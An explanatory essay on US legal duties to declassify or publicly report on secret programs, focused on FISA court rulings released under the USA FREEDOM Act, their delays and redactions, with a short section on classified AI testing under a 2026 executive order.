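# Mandated declassification and unclassified reporting as public accountability for secret programs

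## What duties exist to inform the public about secret programs?

A public reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell the public something about a secret government program. A few laws impose such duties. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence must publish important rulings of a surveillance court that sits in secret, and the director's office must publish yearly counts of how often intelligence agencies use certain surveillance powers. These duties are exceptions to a classification system that otherwise lets the officials who hold a secret decide whether to disclose it.

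### Who classifies, and on what authority

Classified information is information that the government restricts by law to people with a security clearance because its release could damage national security. Presidents set most of the rules. Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order in 1940 to protect information about military and naval installations, and his successors have continued to set the standards by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). Roosevelt cited a specific statute as his authority, while later presidents have cited the Constitution and their general statutory powers. The notable exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress regulated itself in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper notes in her September 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *It's Past Time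 to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in December 2009, sets the current classification rules. Its text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. An official with classification authority may classify information if the government owns, produces or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories (such as military plans, intelligence sources or technological matters relating to national security), and the official can identify or describe the damage that a leak would do. The level depends on whether the expected harm is "damage" (Confidential), "serious damage" (Secret) or "exceptionally grave damage" (Top Secret).

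Few people hold this authority. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations of it in fiscal year 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. But anyone with a clearance who quotes or summarizes a classified document must carry its markings over to the new one, and most secrets are created this way. In 2017, according to Harper, there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. No later figures are available because the office stopped publishing the count when it found the agencies' data too poor to use.

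### Who decides what comes out

Before releasing a classified document, agencies conduct a declassification review, checking line by line what they may release. Under the order, information can be declassified by the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, or people appointed to do so by the head of the same agency. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify intelligence matters after consulting the agency concerned. When a document contains several agencies' secrets, each agency takes part in the decision. Harper describes the State Department approving a release and the CIA then overruling it.

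There is a decent reason to leave the decision with the originating agency. The legal test is damage, and the people who run a program are best placed to know what a rival could learn from a given sentence. However, the sentence may also describe their own mistakes. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment, but the executive branch polices this ban almost entirely by itself. People with clearances may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. The director of the oversight office may require an agency to declassify something it classified in violation of the order, but the agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. Senior officials may release a properly classified fact if they think the public interest outweighs the damage. They do so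 "as an exercise of discretion", and the order gives nobody a right to court review of the choice.

Discretion can also lead officials to disclose too much, or to disclose whatever suits them. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, then acting Director of National Intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Pulte could declassify a lot if he did not care about ruining cyber exploits, harming foreign relationships or getting people killed. A public reporting duty reduces this discretion by fixing in advance what officials must address.

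Whether Congress can impose such a duty over a president's objection is not fully settled. When George W. Bush signed an intelligence law in 2004, he wrote that his authority over classified information "does not depend upon a legislative grant," a statement reprinted in another edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information*. Some lawyers find support for that view in *Egan*, a Supreme Court case about an employee who was refused a security clearance. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* notes that the Court has suggested elsewhere that Congress could write its own classification procedures, subject only to executive privilege. Congress has legislated on classified information many times, while mostly deferring to the executive on what to classify and declassify.

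### Congress and the public

Many laws require reports on secret programs only to Congress, whose committees can receive classified documents but whose committee members may not repeat what they read in them. For example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) rules on surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the US law on intelligence surveillance. From 2008, the government had 45 days to give congressional committees a copy of each ruling that contained a significant interpretation of FISA, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The public had no corresponding right until 2015, and that right had no deadline until 2024.

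A report can also be unclassified and still not reach the public. The government withholds some unclassified information, known as controlled unclassified information (CUI), under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. CUI includes personal information, law enforcement information and business secrets, among other things. So a law that requires an agency to report to Congress "in unclassified form" does not guarantee publication unless it also requires the report to be published.

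### From the 2013 disclosures to the USA FREEDOM Act

For most of its history the FISA court gave the public very little. It heard the government's lawyers alone, in secret, so that the targets of surveillance would not be warned. Peter Swire, a scholar of surveillance law, wrote in 2004 that the details of its procedures were not publicly available, a remark he recalls in Alston & Bird's *The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. That mattered less while the court mainly approved individual wiretaps, on a suspected Soviet agent for instance. After 2001 it began to rule on entire surveillance programs, and those rulings involved new questions about what the law meant. The court could publish its opinions if it chose to, and occasionally did, as EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* explains. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, campaigns for privacy.)

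In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. Among them was a FISA court order for the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The court then published several of its opinions on such programs on its own initiative, allowed outside groups to ask for the release of others, and resisted the government when it tried to withhold opinions that the judges had ordered published. The Obama administration declassified many more. Swire credits both the court and the administration for these releases, and thinks the material shows much stronger oversight than the court's critics had alleged.

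Since June 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act has required the Director of National Intelligence to review each FISA court decision that contains a significant interpretation of law and to make it public "to the greatest extent practicable". Congress gave this duty to the executive rather than the judges, so the government, which is always a party before the court, also decides which parts of a ruling the public can read.

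### Six kinds of duty

The 2015 Act is an example of compelled declassification. Congress names a type of document, and officials must release every document of that type, usually with some passages redacted (blacked out). The Act also provides for a compelled summary. Under its national security waiver, the director may withhold an entire ruling, but only if the Attorney General writes an unclassified statement of what the court decided and the director publishes it.

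Other duties require officials to publish figures or reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues yearly statistics on surveillance. It released those for 2025 on April 1, 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. Congress also often asks for an unclassified report, which anyone may read, with a secret attachment called a classified annex. Executive Order 13526 similarly requires agency heads to periodically review their guides to what is secret, report the results to the oversight office, and release an unclassified version to the public.

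Publication by an independent body is rarer. The Public Interest Declassification Board, whose nine members the President and congressional leaders appoint, is a weak American example because it can only recommend declassification. It reports every year in its own words, and in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) it named two sets of records about the attacks of September 11, 2001 that it wants released, a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting and seventeen interview transcripts. The last form of disclosure is release after a fixed number of years. Under this rule, a record of permanent historical value from September 2001 is due for automatic declassification on December 31, 2026.

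| Kind of duty | Who writes the text | Who decides what to withhold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled declassification (FISA court rulings) | The judges | Director of National Intelligence, consulting the Attorney General | 180 days from the start of the review |
| Compelled summary (same rulings, after a waiver) | Attorney General | The same two officials | None of its own |
| Yearly statistics (surveillance) | ODNI | ODNI, within categories that Congress sets | Yearly |
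| Unclassified report with classified annex | Usually the agency that runs the program | Usually the same agency | Varies by law |
| Publication by an independent body (declassification board) | The board | The President and the agencies, for the records it wants released | Yearly for its report, none for the records |
| Release after a fixed number of years | Whoever wrote the record at the time | The originating agency, subject to an interagency panel | 25 years, with extensions to 50 or 75 |

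It matters a lot who writes the public version. A redacted ruling gives readers the judge's own words and shows where text was removed. When the Attorney General writes a summary instead, the writer heads the department that argued the case, and readers cannot tell what was left out. Congress seems to have recognized this problem, because the summary must specify that it is not part of the court's opinion.

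Release after a fixed number of years differs from the other duties because it doesn't depend on officials acting. Under the 25-year rule, records lose their classification "whether or not the records have been reviewed", and an agency that wants an exemption has to notify the oversight office at least a year ahead and give reasons. It can cite nine grounds, including the identity of human sources, information that would help with weapons of mass destruction, and serious harm to foreign relations. After 50 years, the standard grounds narrow to human sources and key weapon designs, though agencies can ask for more in extraordinary cases. Any exemption beyond 75 years needs the panel's approval. Release is slower in practice. The National Archives cannot declassify other agencies' records in its custody and has to refer them back, and Harper says releases stall for decades as a result. The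 rule is also a president's order, so a later president can rewrite it without Congress.

### How the Freedom of Information Act differs

The best-known American tool for obtaining government records is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. FOIA takes more staff time than any other kind of declassification work. In fiscal year 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 539 full-time employees working on FOIA, out of 1,384 for all declassification work, compared with 38 for declassification required by a law or regulation.

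FOIA starts with a request and reaches only records that already exist. The requester has to know or guess that a document exists and describe it well enough for an agency to find it. The agency does not have to write a summary, count anything or explain a program, and it may withhold properly classified information. Executive Order 13526 also lets it refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record when the record's existence is itself classified. The order lets the agency classify a document after someone has requested it, if the agency head or another senior official takes part in the decision and judges each document separately. A public reporting duty, by contrast, applies without a request and can require the government to produce a text that no official would otherwise have written.

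### The case of secret AI development

The same gap now exists for artificial intelligence. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to build a classified test of the cyber capabilities of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In the opinion piece *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) grants that a secret test keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. She objects that companies will presumably learn how their own models scored while the public learns nothing, since the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

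Classified AI development is the building or testing of AI systems in a program whose work is classified, whether the government runs it or a company does the work on its behalf. Such a program would produce safety findings, meaning results about a system's dangerous capabilities, failures of alignment or control, or incidents. Officials could probably classify many of these findings under the existing categories, which include technological matters and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security. A release after 25 years would come too late for anyone to act on it, and a FOIA requester would have to know what to ask for. The remaining duties apply without a request, and some work within months. Could they keep the public informed about these findings?

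## Why tell the public when elected overseers are already briefed?

Members of congressional committees already read classified documents about secret programs, FISA court judges rule on surveillance, and inspectors general investigate their own agencies. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010), a law review article that mostly criticizes secrecy, sets out the main drawbacks of telling the public as well. Disclosure can help an adversary or expose private facts about people in government files, and officials may debate less freely if they expect an audience. Reviewing documents one at a time is also more expensive than withholding whole categories. Anyone who wants a public reporting duty therefore has to explain what the public would add to existing oversight.

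### Justifying the decision to keep a secret

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that voters need to know what their government does in order to hold it to account, but that some policies they want would fail if the government announced them. His rule in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) is that a government may keep a policy secret only if it publicly justifies the secrecy. An earlier version, in a 1996 book he wrote with Amy Gutmann, allows officials to hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) illustrates the rule with a president who wants secret prisons. The president would need public approval to have such prisons at all, but could stay silent about any particular one.

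How much Thompson's rule demands depends on how broadly officials may describe the policy. The executive order on classification publicly lists the kinds of information officials may hide, but Pozen points out that it gives citizens much more warning of some secrets than of others. Americans expect their government to conceal the names of undercover agents. During the Second World War they also expected military secrets, but they had no reason to suspect that the government was running radiation experiments on human subjects. A government could technically satisfy Thompson's rule by announcing that it develops weapons, without telling the public anything new.

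Officials could also ask themselves privately whether they could defend a secret in public, which is roughly Immanuel Kant's test of publicity. The philosopher David Luban doubts that this is enough. He argues, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that officials are most likely to write policies that could survive publicity if they expect the policies to be made public.

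### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen's distinction between shallow and deep secrets helps explain why a vague description isn't enough. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding information from them and can partly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence it. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if people know that an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if nobody outside the agency knows that it has any.

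Most secrets fall somewhere in between. Pozen places them by asking how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out. Suppose the CIA's leaders plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister and tell only a few people in the White House. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would barely enlarge the group, but their job is to enforce the law, which forbids such killings, so they may well take objections to other officials. Even if the public learned of the plot just after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret, because outsiders would have found out too late to influence the decision.

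Pozen thinks FOIA requests and lawsuits may push officials towards deeper secrecy, since a program nobody has heard of attracts neither. He considers reporting duties more promising.

However, Pozen's argument doesn't lead directly to public reports. He wants the people who know a secret to be diverse but not necessarily numerous. If publication is too dangerous, he thinks officials should tell Congress. If that isn't feasible, they should consult other agencies or, failing that, more people in their own. A defender of closed committees could accept most of this. Pozen wants the public to know what types of activity the government undertakes, why it undertakes them, and under what procedures and legal authority, but not the details of specific operations.

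Pozen's main contrast comes from the George W. Bush administration. Officials debated the use of Guantánamo as a detention center, and the public soon knew about it. The CIA's network of secret prisons abroad stayed hidden until the *Washington Post* revealed it in late 2005, perhaps four years after the CIA set it up. He considers the prisons the better symbol of the administration's zeal for deep secrecy. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, points out that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, a problem this ranking can obscure. Knowing that a secret exists is useful only if someone can act on that knowledge.

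### Secret law

The public has a stronger claim to know the legal rules for a secret program than to know most of what the program does. Dakota Rudesill (2015), in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*, finds secret law in all three branches of the US government. He defines it as "legal authorities that require compliance" but that the government has classified or otherwise withheld from the public. Secret FISA court rulings are one example. Elizabeth Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, used FOIA requests to estimate how common some other kinds are. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that bind the executive branch, and at least a fifth of those it issued between 1998 and 2013 were classified. The United States also made 807 secret agreements with other countries between 2004 and 2014, 42 percent of its international agreements in that period.

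A secret rule is more worrying than a secret operation, which may end within days, because the rule governs many future operations and is hard to change. A secret interpretation can also make the published law misleading. In the early 2000s the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. Anyone who read those laws at the time would have been wrong about what the government believed it could do. Secrecy also kept out critics who might have caught errors in the office's opinions. When Jack Goldsmith took over the office in 2003, he found the opinions "sloppily reasoned" and took the unprecedented step of withdrawing them.

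Officials object that publishing the rules for surveillance would warn its targets. Goitein responds with the example of President Bush's warrantless wiretapping program, which the government had said needed to stay secret to work. After leaks exposed the program, the administration asked Congress to continue it under a public law. The result was Section 702, the part of FISA that allows warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad, and officials have praised its effectiveness ever since. People who run a program have reasons to praise it, so this example doesn't prove that disclosure did no harm, but it does count against the claim that the program depended on secrecy.

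A harder problem is that legal analysis may be so mixed with operational facts that nothing readable remains once an agency removes them. Goitein accepts this is true of some existing documents, but she thinks authors would write differently if they knew in advance that they had to publish. The FISA court started writing some opinions this way after the 2013 disclosures.

Rudesill and Goitein disagree about how much secret law to tolerate. Rudesill would allow some. In a 2016 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he suggests that the Justice Department could post a notice whenever it issues a secret opinion, so that citizens can ask Congress to review it. Congress would see all secret law, which would expire or become public after about four years. Goitein also proposes a four-year limit, with at most two renewals, and a public index listing each secret rule by date and subject. But she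 would forbid secrecy for pure legal analysis and for any interpretation that claims to exempt the executive branch from a statute.

### What cleared overseers can and cannot do

The main reason to leave oversight to people with clearances is that they can read the details. A public report has to omit targets and methods, and readers may misjudge what is left. For instance, critics have called the FISA court a rubber stamp because it has approved nearly all the surveillance orders the government requested. Pozen thinks they have a point but overlook how much the court makes officials change requests before approving them. A cleared committee can ask to see those changes, whereas a newspaper reader has only the approval rate. Partial disclosure also leads to demands for more. William Colby, a former Director of Central Intelligence whom Sagar quotes, told Congress that publishing a single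 figure for the intelligence budget would immediately start a debate about what it included and why it had gone up or down.

Overseers often don't see the details either. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the warrantless wiretapping from the news. "What do I know?" Senator Ron Wyden said in 2006. "I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." The Bush administration often limited its most sensitive briefings to the Gang of Eight, the leaders of both chambers and of their intelligence committees. It also tried to stop them from sharing what they heard with other members or even cleared staff. According to Pozen, these briefings led to little pushback at the time. He thinks the simplest and most important reform would be to let cleared staff attend, which would require no public disclosure.

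Better access wouldn't fix overseers' incentives, a problem that Goldsmith has described and Goitein takes up. A committee member who wins a secret fight with an intelligence agency can't tell voters about it, but if a terrorist attack follows, the public will hear who tried to restrict the agency. Judges may examine classified records in a FOIA case, but in 2003 a federal appeals court said it had found it "unwise to undertake searching judicial review" of the executive's predictions of harm. Inspectors general can investigate a program once others know about it, but Pozen doubts that they can check officials who are still deciding what to do.

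The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records comes close to a test of whether public knowledge makes a difference. The FISA court approved the program in May 2006, and the government shared the court's reading of the law only with selected members or committees of Congress. Over the next seven years, Congress twice renewed the Patriot Act, the program's legal basis. After the public learned of the program in 2013, Congress let the law lapse for two days in June 2015 and then passed a new one that ended the program. Publicity therefore seems to have changed what Congress was willing to do about a program that some of its members already knew about. This is only one case, and the public learned of the program from a leaked court order much more specific than most official reports.

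### Can a public report earn trust?

Even readers who perfectly understand the published part of a document cannot check officials' claim that releasing the rest would damage national security. As Sagar explains, they would have to weigh the harm of disclosure against its value, which nobody can do in public without revealing the secret. So the executive does the weighing, even though the public wanted disclosure because it feared the executive might abuse secrecy. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Counting secrets doesn't show whether they are justified, because a government that keeps millions of them might need them all.

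Thompson's rule runs into the same difficulty. Explaining why something is secret can reveal it, so officials also decide how much explanation is safe, and they may offer only very general reasons. Jeremy Bentham proposed judging officials once secrecy no longer serves a purpose, but the executive decides when that is. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, for example, President Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold earlier presidents' papers.

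Sagar also thinks that giving a committee the final say would not help. Its members could not each be free to publish whatever they thought improper, so they would have to vote. A majority from the president's party might cover up for him, and a majority from the other party might release or withhold information for its own advantage. Citizens could not tell whether either was happening. Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) extends the argument and concludes, in a line the Claremont Review of Books quotes, that the executive's "stranglehold over the flow of national security information" leaves little reason to expect lawmakers to uncover what a president has decided to conceal. He turns instead to leaks, though their illegality is a separate problem. Steven Aftergood, who has long studied government secrecy, called the argument fresh and original in his 2014 review of the book.

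Sagar seems to be right that when officials choose what to leave out of a report, the report can't show that they chose honestly. But his argument is weaker against a duty to publish that takes away some of that choice. One of his examples is the total US intelligence budget, which the executive had repeatedly refused to publish because doing so might expose sources and methods. In 2007, the year his article appeared, Congress passed a law requiring the government to publish it. For that one number, legislators had weighed the harm themselves, in advance and in public, and citizens no longer had to rely on an official's judgment.

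The executive branch is also less unified than Sagar's comparison implies. Aftergood's *Reducing Government Secrecy: Finding What Works* (2009), which Pozen cites, reviews the research on overclassification and recommends reforms. One measure with a track record is the interagency panel that hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document. Goitein finds that agencies on this panel view one another's claims with healthy skepticism. The panel wouldn't satisfy Sagar, because its members still work for the president, but they can read the withheld text and usually have no mistakes of their own to hide in it.

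### When a public report adds something

A public report can inform people who were not briefed, even if it doesn't prove that the government behaved well. Most members of Congress do not sit on the intelligence committees and may first learn of a program from a public report. Someone who wants to challenge a rule in court has to know that the rule exists. A reporter who knows the date of a secret opinion can file a FOIA request for it. Few people will read the report, but the legal theorist Lon Fuller thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred read them, and the same is probably true here. As Pozen notes, officials with a duty to report can still stay silent, and outsiders may never find out, but the officials would be breaking the law, and Congress would have better grounds to punish them if it found out.

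For public reporting to work, the report has to contain something that people outside the cleared group did not know and could not easily have guessed. The types of activity and the legal authority for them are good candidates. The description should be specific enough that a reader in the 1940s would have learned of experiments on human subjects, not only of military research. The report also has to come out while people can still act on it, for example before Congress votes on renewing a power, and annual reports are often too late for that.

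Pozen also notes that Congress cannot specify every disclosure in advance, because it cannot predict everything voters will later want to know. Very detailed disclosure duties create work for Congress as well as the agencies, and very strict ones would defeat legitimate secrecy. He suggests asking agencies to disclose general policy choices and legal interpretations publicly, and to brief Congress on sensitive details.

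Combining secret briefings with public reports also provides a partial check on honesty, because committee members who have read the secret version can tell whether the public one is misleading. They may not be able to reveal why, but they can press officials to correct it. A public report is of little help in judging whether a particular operation was wise, however, because that depends on details the report has to leave out.

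## How are secret surveillance court rulings made public?

Rudesill and Goitein describe FISA court rulings as one kind of secret law. Since 2015, the government has had to publish the important ones under section 1872 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added through the USA FREEDOM Act. The court's orders are still classified when it issues them, and the public generally can't read them then or soon afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains.

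### From ruling to release

The duty covers each "decision, order, or opinion" that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". It applies to rulings of the FISA court and of the three-judge Court of Review, which hears appeals from it. A routine order to wiretap one suspect would not normally qualify. A ruling would probably qualify if it decided which companies must help with surveillance, or whether a way of searching data violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The phrase "any provision of law" is broader than the pre-2015 requirement for sending rulings to congressional committees, which covered only interpretations of FISA itself.

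Congress did not define "significant", but it gave one example: a new or significant interpretation of the phrase "specific selection term". The 2015 ban on bulk collection requires the government to name such a term, which identifies a particular person, account, address or device, when it demands business records under FISA. If the court accepted a much looser reading, officials might be able to collect records in bulk again, and Congress evidently wanted the public to learn of such a ruling this time.

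The Director of National Intelligence carries out the review in consultation with the Attorney General, and EPIC reads the law as letting the director determine which rulings are significant. The judges have no formal part in that decision, though they make a similar judgment when deciding whether to appoint an amicus curiae, an outside lawyer or technical expert who advises the court. The court must appoint one in a case with a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. Congress did not connect the two tests, so the director does not have to agree with a judge who thinks a question is novel.

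After the review, the director must publish as much of the ruling as is practicable. A redacted version is enough, and the law sets no minimum for how much text must remain readable.

The director may instead use the national security waiver, but only after determining that withholding the whole ruling is necessary to protect national security or properly classified intelligence sources or methods. The Attorney General's summary must then describe, as far as national security allows, how the question arose and any important interpretation of a statute, the Constitution or another legal authority on which the decision relied.

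The director could black out nearly every line of a ruling and call it a redacted release, and the Attorney General would then not have to give the public a summary. Readers might learn less from that release than from a waiver, which requires a summary. The director would have to claim that releasing more was not practicable, but section 1872 does not assign anyone to check that claim.

### The 180-day limit

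Under the deadline that Congress added in April 2024, officials must finish each review "as soon as practicable" and within 180 days. The 180 days run from the start of the review, not from the date of the ruling, and the law does not say when a review must start. It also sets no separate deadline for posting the ruling once the review is finished. Officials could therefore stall before or after the review without clearly exceeding the 180 days.

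The government has publicly described a stricter schedule in its documentation, with reviews "within 180 days of issuance", according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Two senators used that 180-day period when they called a March 2026 ruling overdue.

The table below also counts time from the date of the ruling, because outsiders rarely learn when a review began. The dates come from ODNI's announcements, Lawfare's *Summary* of the November 2020 ruling, and ODNI's yearly statistics as Intelligence Community News reports them.

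| Date of ruling | Date of release | Days | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2020 | April 26, 2021 | 159 | Approved another year of Section 702 |
| September 27, 2021 | May 19, 2023 | 599 | Approved a new FBI search technique, with limits |
| April 21, 2022 | May 19, 2023 | 393 | Approved another year of Section 702 and a new NSA technique |
| January 2025 (ODNI gives no day) | July 11, 2025 | 161 to 191 | Refused an FBI surveillance technique |
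| February 20, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | 180 | Refused rules for using Section 702 against drug trafficking |
| March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 | Approved another year of Section 702 |
| April 9, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | 132 | Approved the revised drug trafficking rules |

Both of the very long delays came before the 2024 amendment. Since then, ODNI has released two rulings within days of the 180-day mark, one of them on the last possible day. The April 2025 ruling came out sooner, but only because ODNI released it with the February one. The limit therefore seems to have prevented the worst delays without making ordinary releases faster, since the 2020 ruling took 159 days with no deadline. The instruction to finish "as soon as practicable" appears to have had little effect. But seven rulings is a small sample, and a table of delays can include only rulings that the government has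 released.

Even 180 days is a long delay, because the court approves Section 702 surveillance for about a year at a time. A ruling released after six months describes rules that are already halfway to expiring. In the drug trafficking case, the court found in February 2025 that the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and handling the new intelligence did not adequately protect Americans, and so violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April. The public could not read about the violation until August, which was too late to influence the fix, though readers could still use the ruling to judge the agencies or argue about the next renewal.

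### How ODNI carries out a review

ODNI (2025) described its procedure when it released the two drug trafficking rulings in August 2025. It consulted the Justice Department, the NSA, the CIA and the FBI to identify information that had to stay secret because its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. It also worked with them to identify any classified information that it should put forward for release anyway because the public interest was strong enough, which Executive Order 13526 permits. ODNI said that many of the redactions hid details about targets, techniques and technology that adversaries could use to avoid detection. It said it was releasing the legal analysis behind the court's finding.

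ODNI also said the review had made sure that no redaction broke the order's ban on hiding violations, errors or embarrassment. It did not say who checked this or whether the check had led anyone to restore a passage. It had used almost the same sentence in July, when it released the ruling against the FBI's surveillance technique (ODNI, 2025), and used it again in September for the yearly Section 702 ruling (ODNI, 2025). ODNI consults the same agencies whose conduct the court has been judging, and the repeated statement is little evidence that they were strict with themselves.

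The contents of the released rulings are better evidence. ODNI has published two refusals by the court and long accounts of FBI violations that badly embarrassed the bureau. So some unflattering information does get through the review, but outsiders can't tell whether all of it does.

People with clearances are in a better position to check the redactions. When ODNI released two rulings in May 2023, it said in *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023) that it had given the full versions to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that examines surveillance programs, "along with the basis for the redactions". These readers can compare the full and redacted versions and object in private if a redaction looks self-serving. ODNI's three 2025 announcements mention giving Congress the classified rulings but not the reasons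 for the redactions, though ODNI may have supplied them anyway.

### The ruling of April 2022

The best-known ruling released under section 1872 came out of the yearly approval process. Each year the government submits certifications, which specify the categories of foreign intelligence it wants to collect under Section 702. It also submits rules for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans, and running queries, which are searches of communications that an agency has already collected. The court examines both the written rules and how agencies have followed them, so the government has to tell it about violations. This is why rulings that formally approve the certifications also describe so many violations.

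The government submitted its 2021 certifications in October 2021. The court extended its review twice, first to get more information about the FBI's query violations, and then to learn more about the violations and a new NSA technique. It ruled on April 21, 2022.

The FBI may search the collected data for an American's communications only if the search is reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The government found that more than 278,000 of the bureau's searches had broken the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. FBI staff had searched for information about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the racial justice protests of 2020, and donors to a congressional campaign, as AP's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence* (2023) reported from the "heavily blacked-out" text. The court warned that it could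 cut the number of FBI staff with access to the data if the violations continued, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. But it approved the FBI's rules because the bureau had changed its systems, training and oversight.

The judges already knew about the violations. EPIC's list of published rulings shows that the court held in October 2018 that the FBI's procedures for searching the data violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and that the Court of Review partly upheld this in 2019. In November 2020 the court described 40 searches that the FBI had made for domestic criminal investigations without the court's approval, and expressed concern about "apparent widespread" violations. In September 2021 it said that the government's reporting on the problem "strains credulity". Because these rulings are public, readers can follow the problem over several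 years and see that the judges kept letting the program continue. A yearly count of violations would not have shown how the judges responded. The rulings give some support both to the view that the court is a rubber stamp and to the view that it slowly forced the FBI to reform.

ODNI released the April 2022 ruling 393 days after the court issued it. The congressional committees should have received a classified copy within 45 days, by early June 2022, so their members could have known about the violations for almost a year before voters did. The yearly approval granted in the ruling could also have expired before the release.

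The delay helped the FBI respond. Its officials said that the violations predated fixes that began in the summer of 2021, and in May 2023 the public had little recent evidence to test this claim. Two months later ODNI released two more redacted rulings. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance* (2023), these described numerous recent violations, including surveillance of a sitting state judge. The FBI's claim has held up fairly well since then. In its March 2025 ruling, the court said that the reforms seemed to be improving the bureau's record.

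### What Congress did next

Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018, extended it briefly in December 2023, and renewed it for two years in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The ruling had been public for eleven months before the April vote, so its release was slow but early enough to matter.

The 2024 act also added the 180-day limit. Since it passed, the law has required approval, a written justification and a record when staff search the data for Americans' communications, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. EPIC objects that the act mostly turned the FBI's existing procedures into law while significantly expanding the surveillance.

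In April 2026 the oversight board's staff reported that the FBI had complied with the newest query rules 98.5 percent of the time and was searching for Americans far less often, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a law blog post that argues for renewing the program. The staff inferred that the changes were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents might now be reluctant to run proper ones. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general had put compliance at about the same level, but could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", IBTimes UK reports.

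Publicity about this ruling can't have caused the FBI's fixes, because the FBI began them almost two years before the public saw the ruling. Pressure from the court and from officials with clearances is a better explanation. Publication probably mattered more in Congress, because it let lawmakers outside the intelligence committees cite the violations and let voters ask about them. The resulting law also makes it harder for a later FBI director to drop the new procedures. But the committees had their own classified copies, and nobody can say what Congress would have done if the ruling had stayed secret.

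### What a reader can and can't learn

Readers of the redacted November 2020 ruling can still learn what the NSA must establish before it collects from an email address or phone number, as Lawfare explains. The NSA must have reason to believe that the target is a foreigner outside the United States, and must expect the target to yield intelligence relevant to an approved certification. Afterwards, it must keep checking whether targets are inside the country.

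Readers can also follow the judge's reasoning on small points. The government wanted to let managers in a second part of the National Counterterrorism Center approve the sharing of information about Americans, explaining that it had moved one team of analysts there. The presiding judge, James Boasberg, noted that the change would "expand the universe of individuals" who could give approval and could affect other groups in that part of the center, although only one team had moved. Details like these help show whether the court reads what the government sends it, which approval statistics can't show.

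The government redacted the number of certifications in that ruling and much of their content. But the title of the court's September 2021 order, which is also public, lists certifications 2020-A, 2020-B and 2020-C. Officials may have decided in the meantime that the number was harmless, or it may never have needed protection. Either way, a redaction reflects what cautious officials thought at the time, and it can look odd a few years later.

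The public learns less from a redacted ruling when it concerns a new technique. Much of the April 2022 ruling concerned what ODNI called a "highly sensitive technique" that the NSA wanted to use under Section 702. ODNI kept most of the court's analysis of it secret (beginning on page 81), including how the technique worked and whom the NSA wanted to use it on. In its place, ODNI declassified only the fact that the NSA could use a sensitive technique on targets overseas in a way that the NSA reasonably expected would not pick up any communications of Americans.

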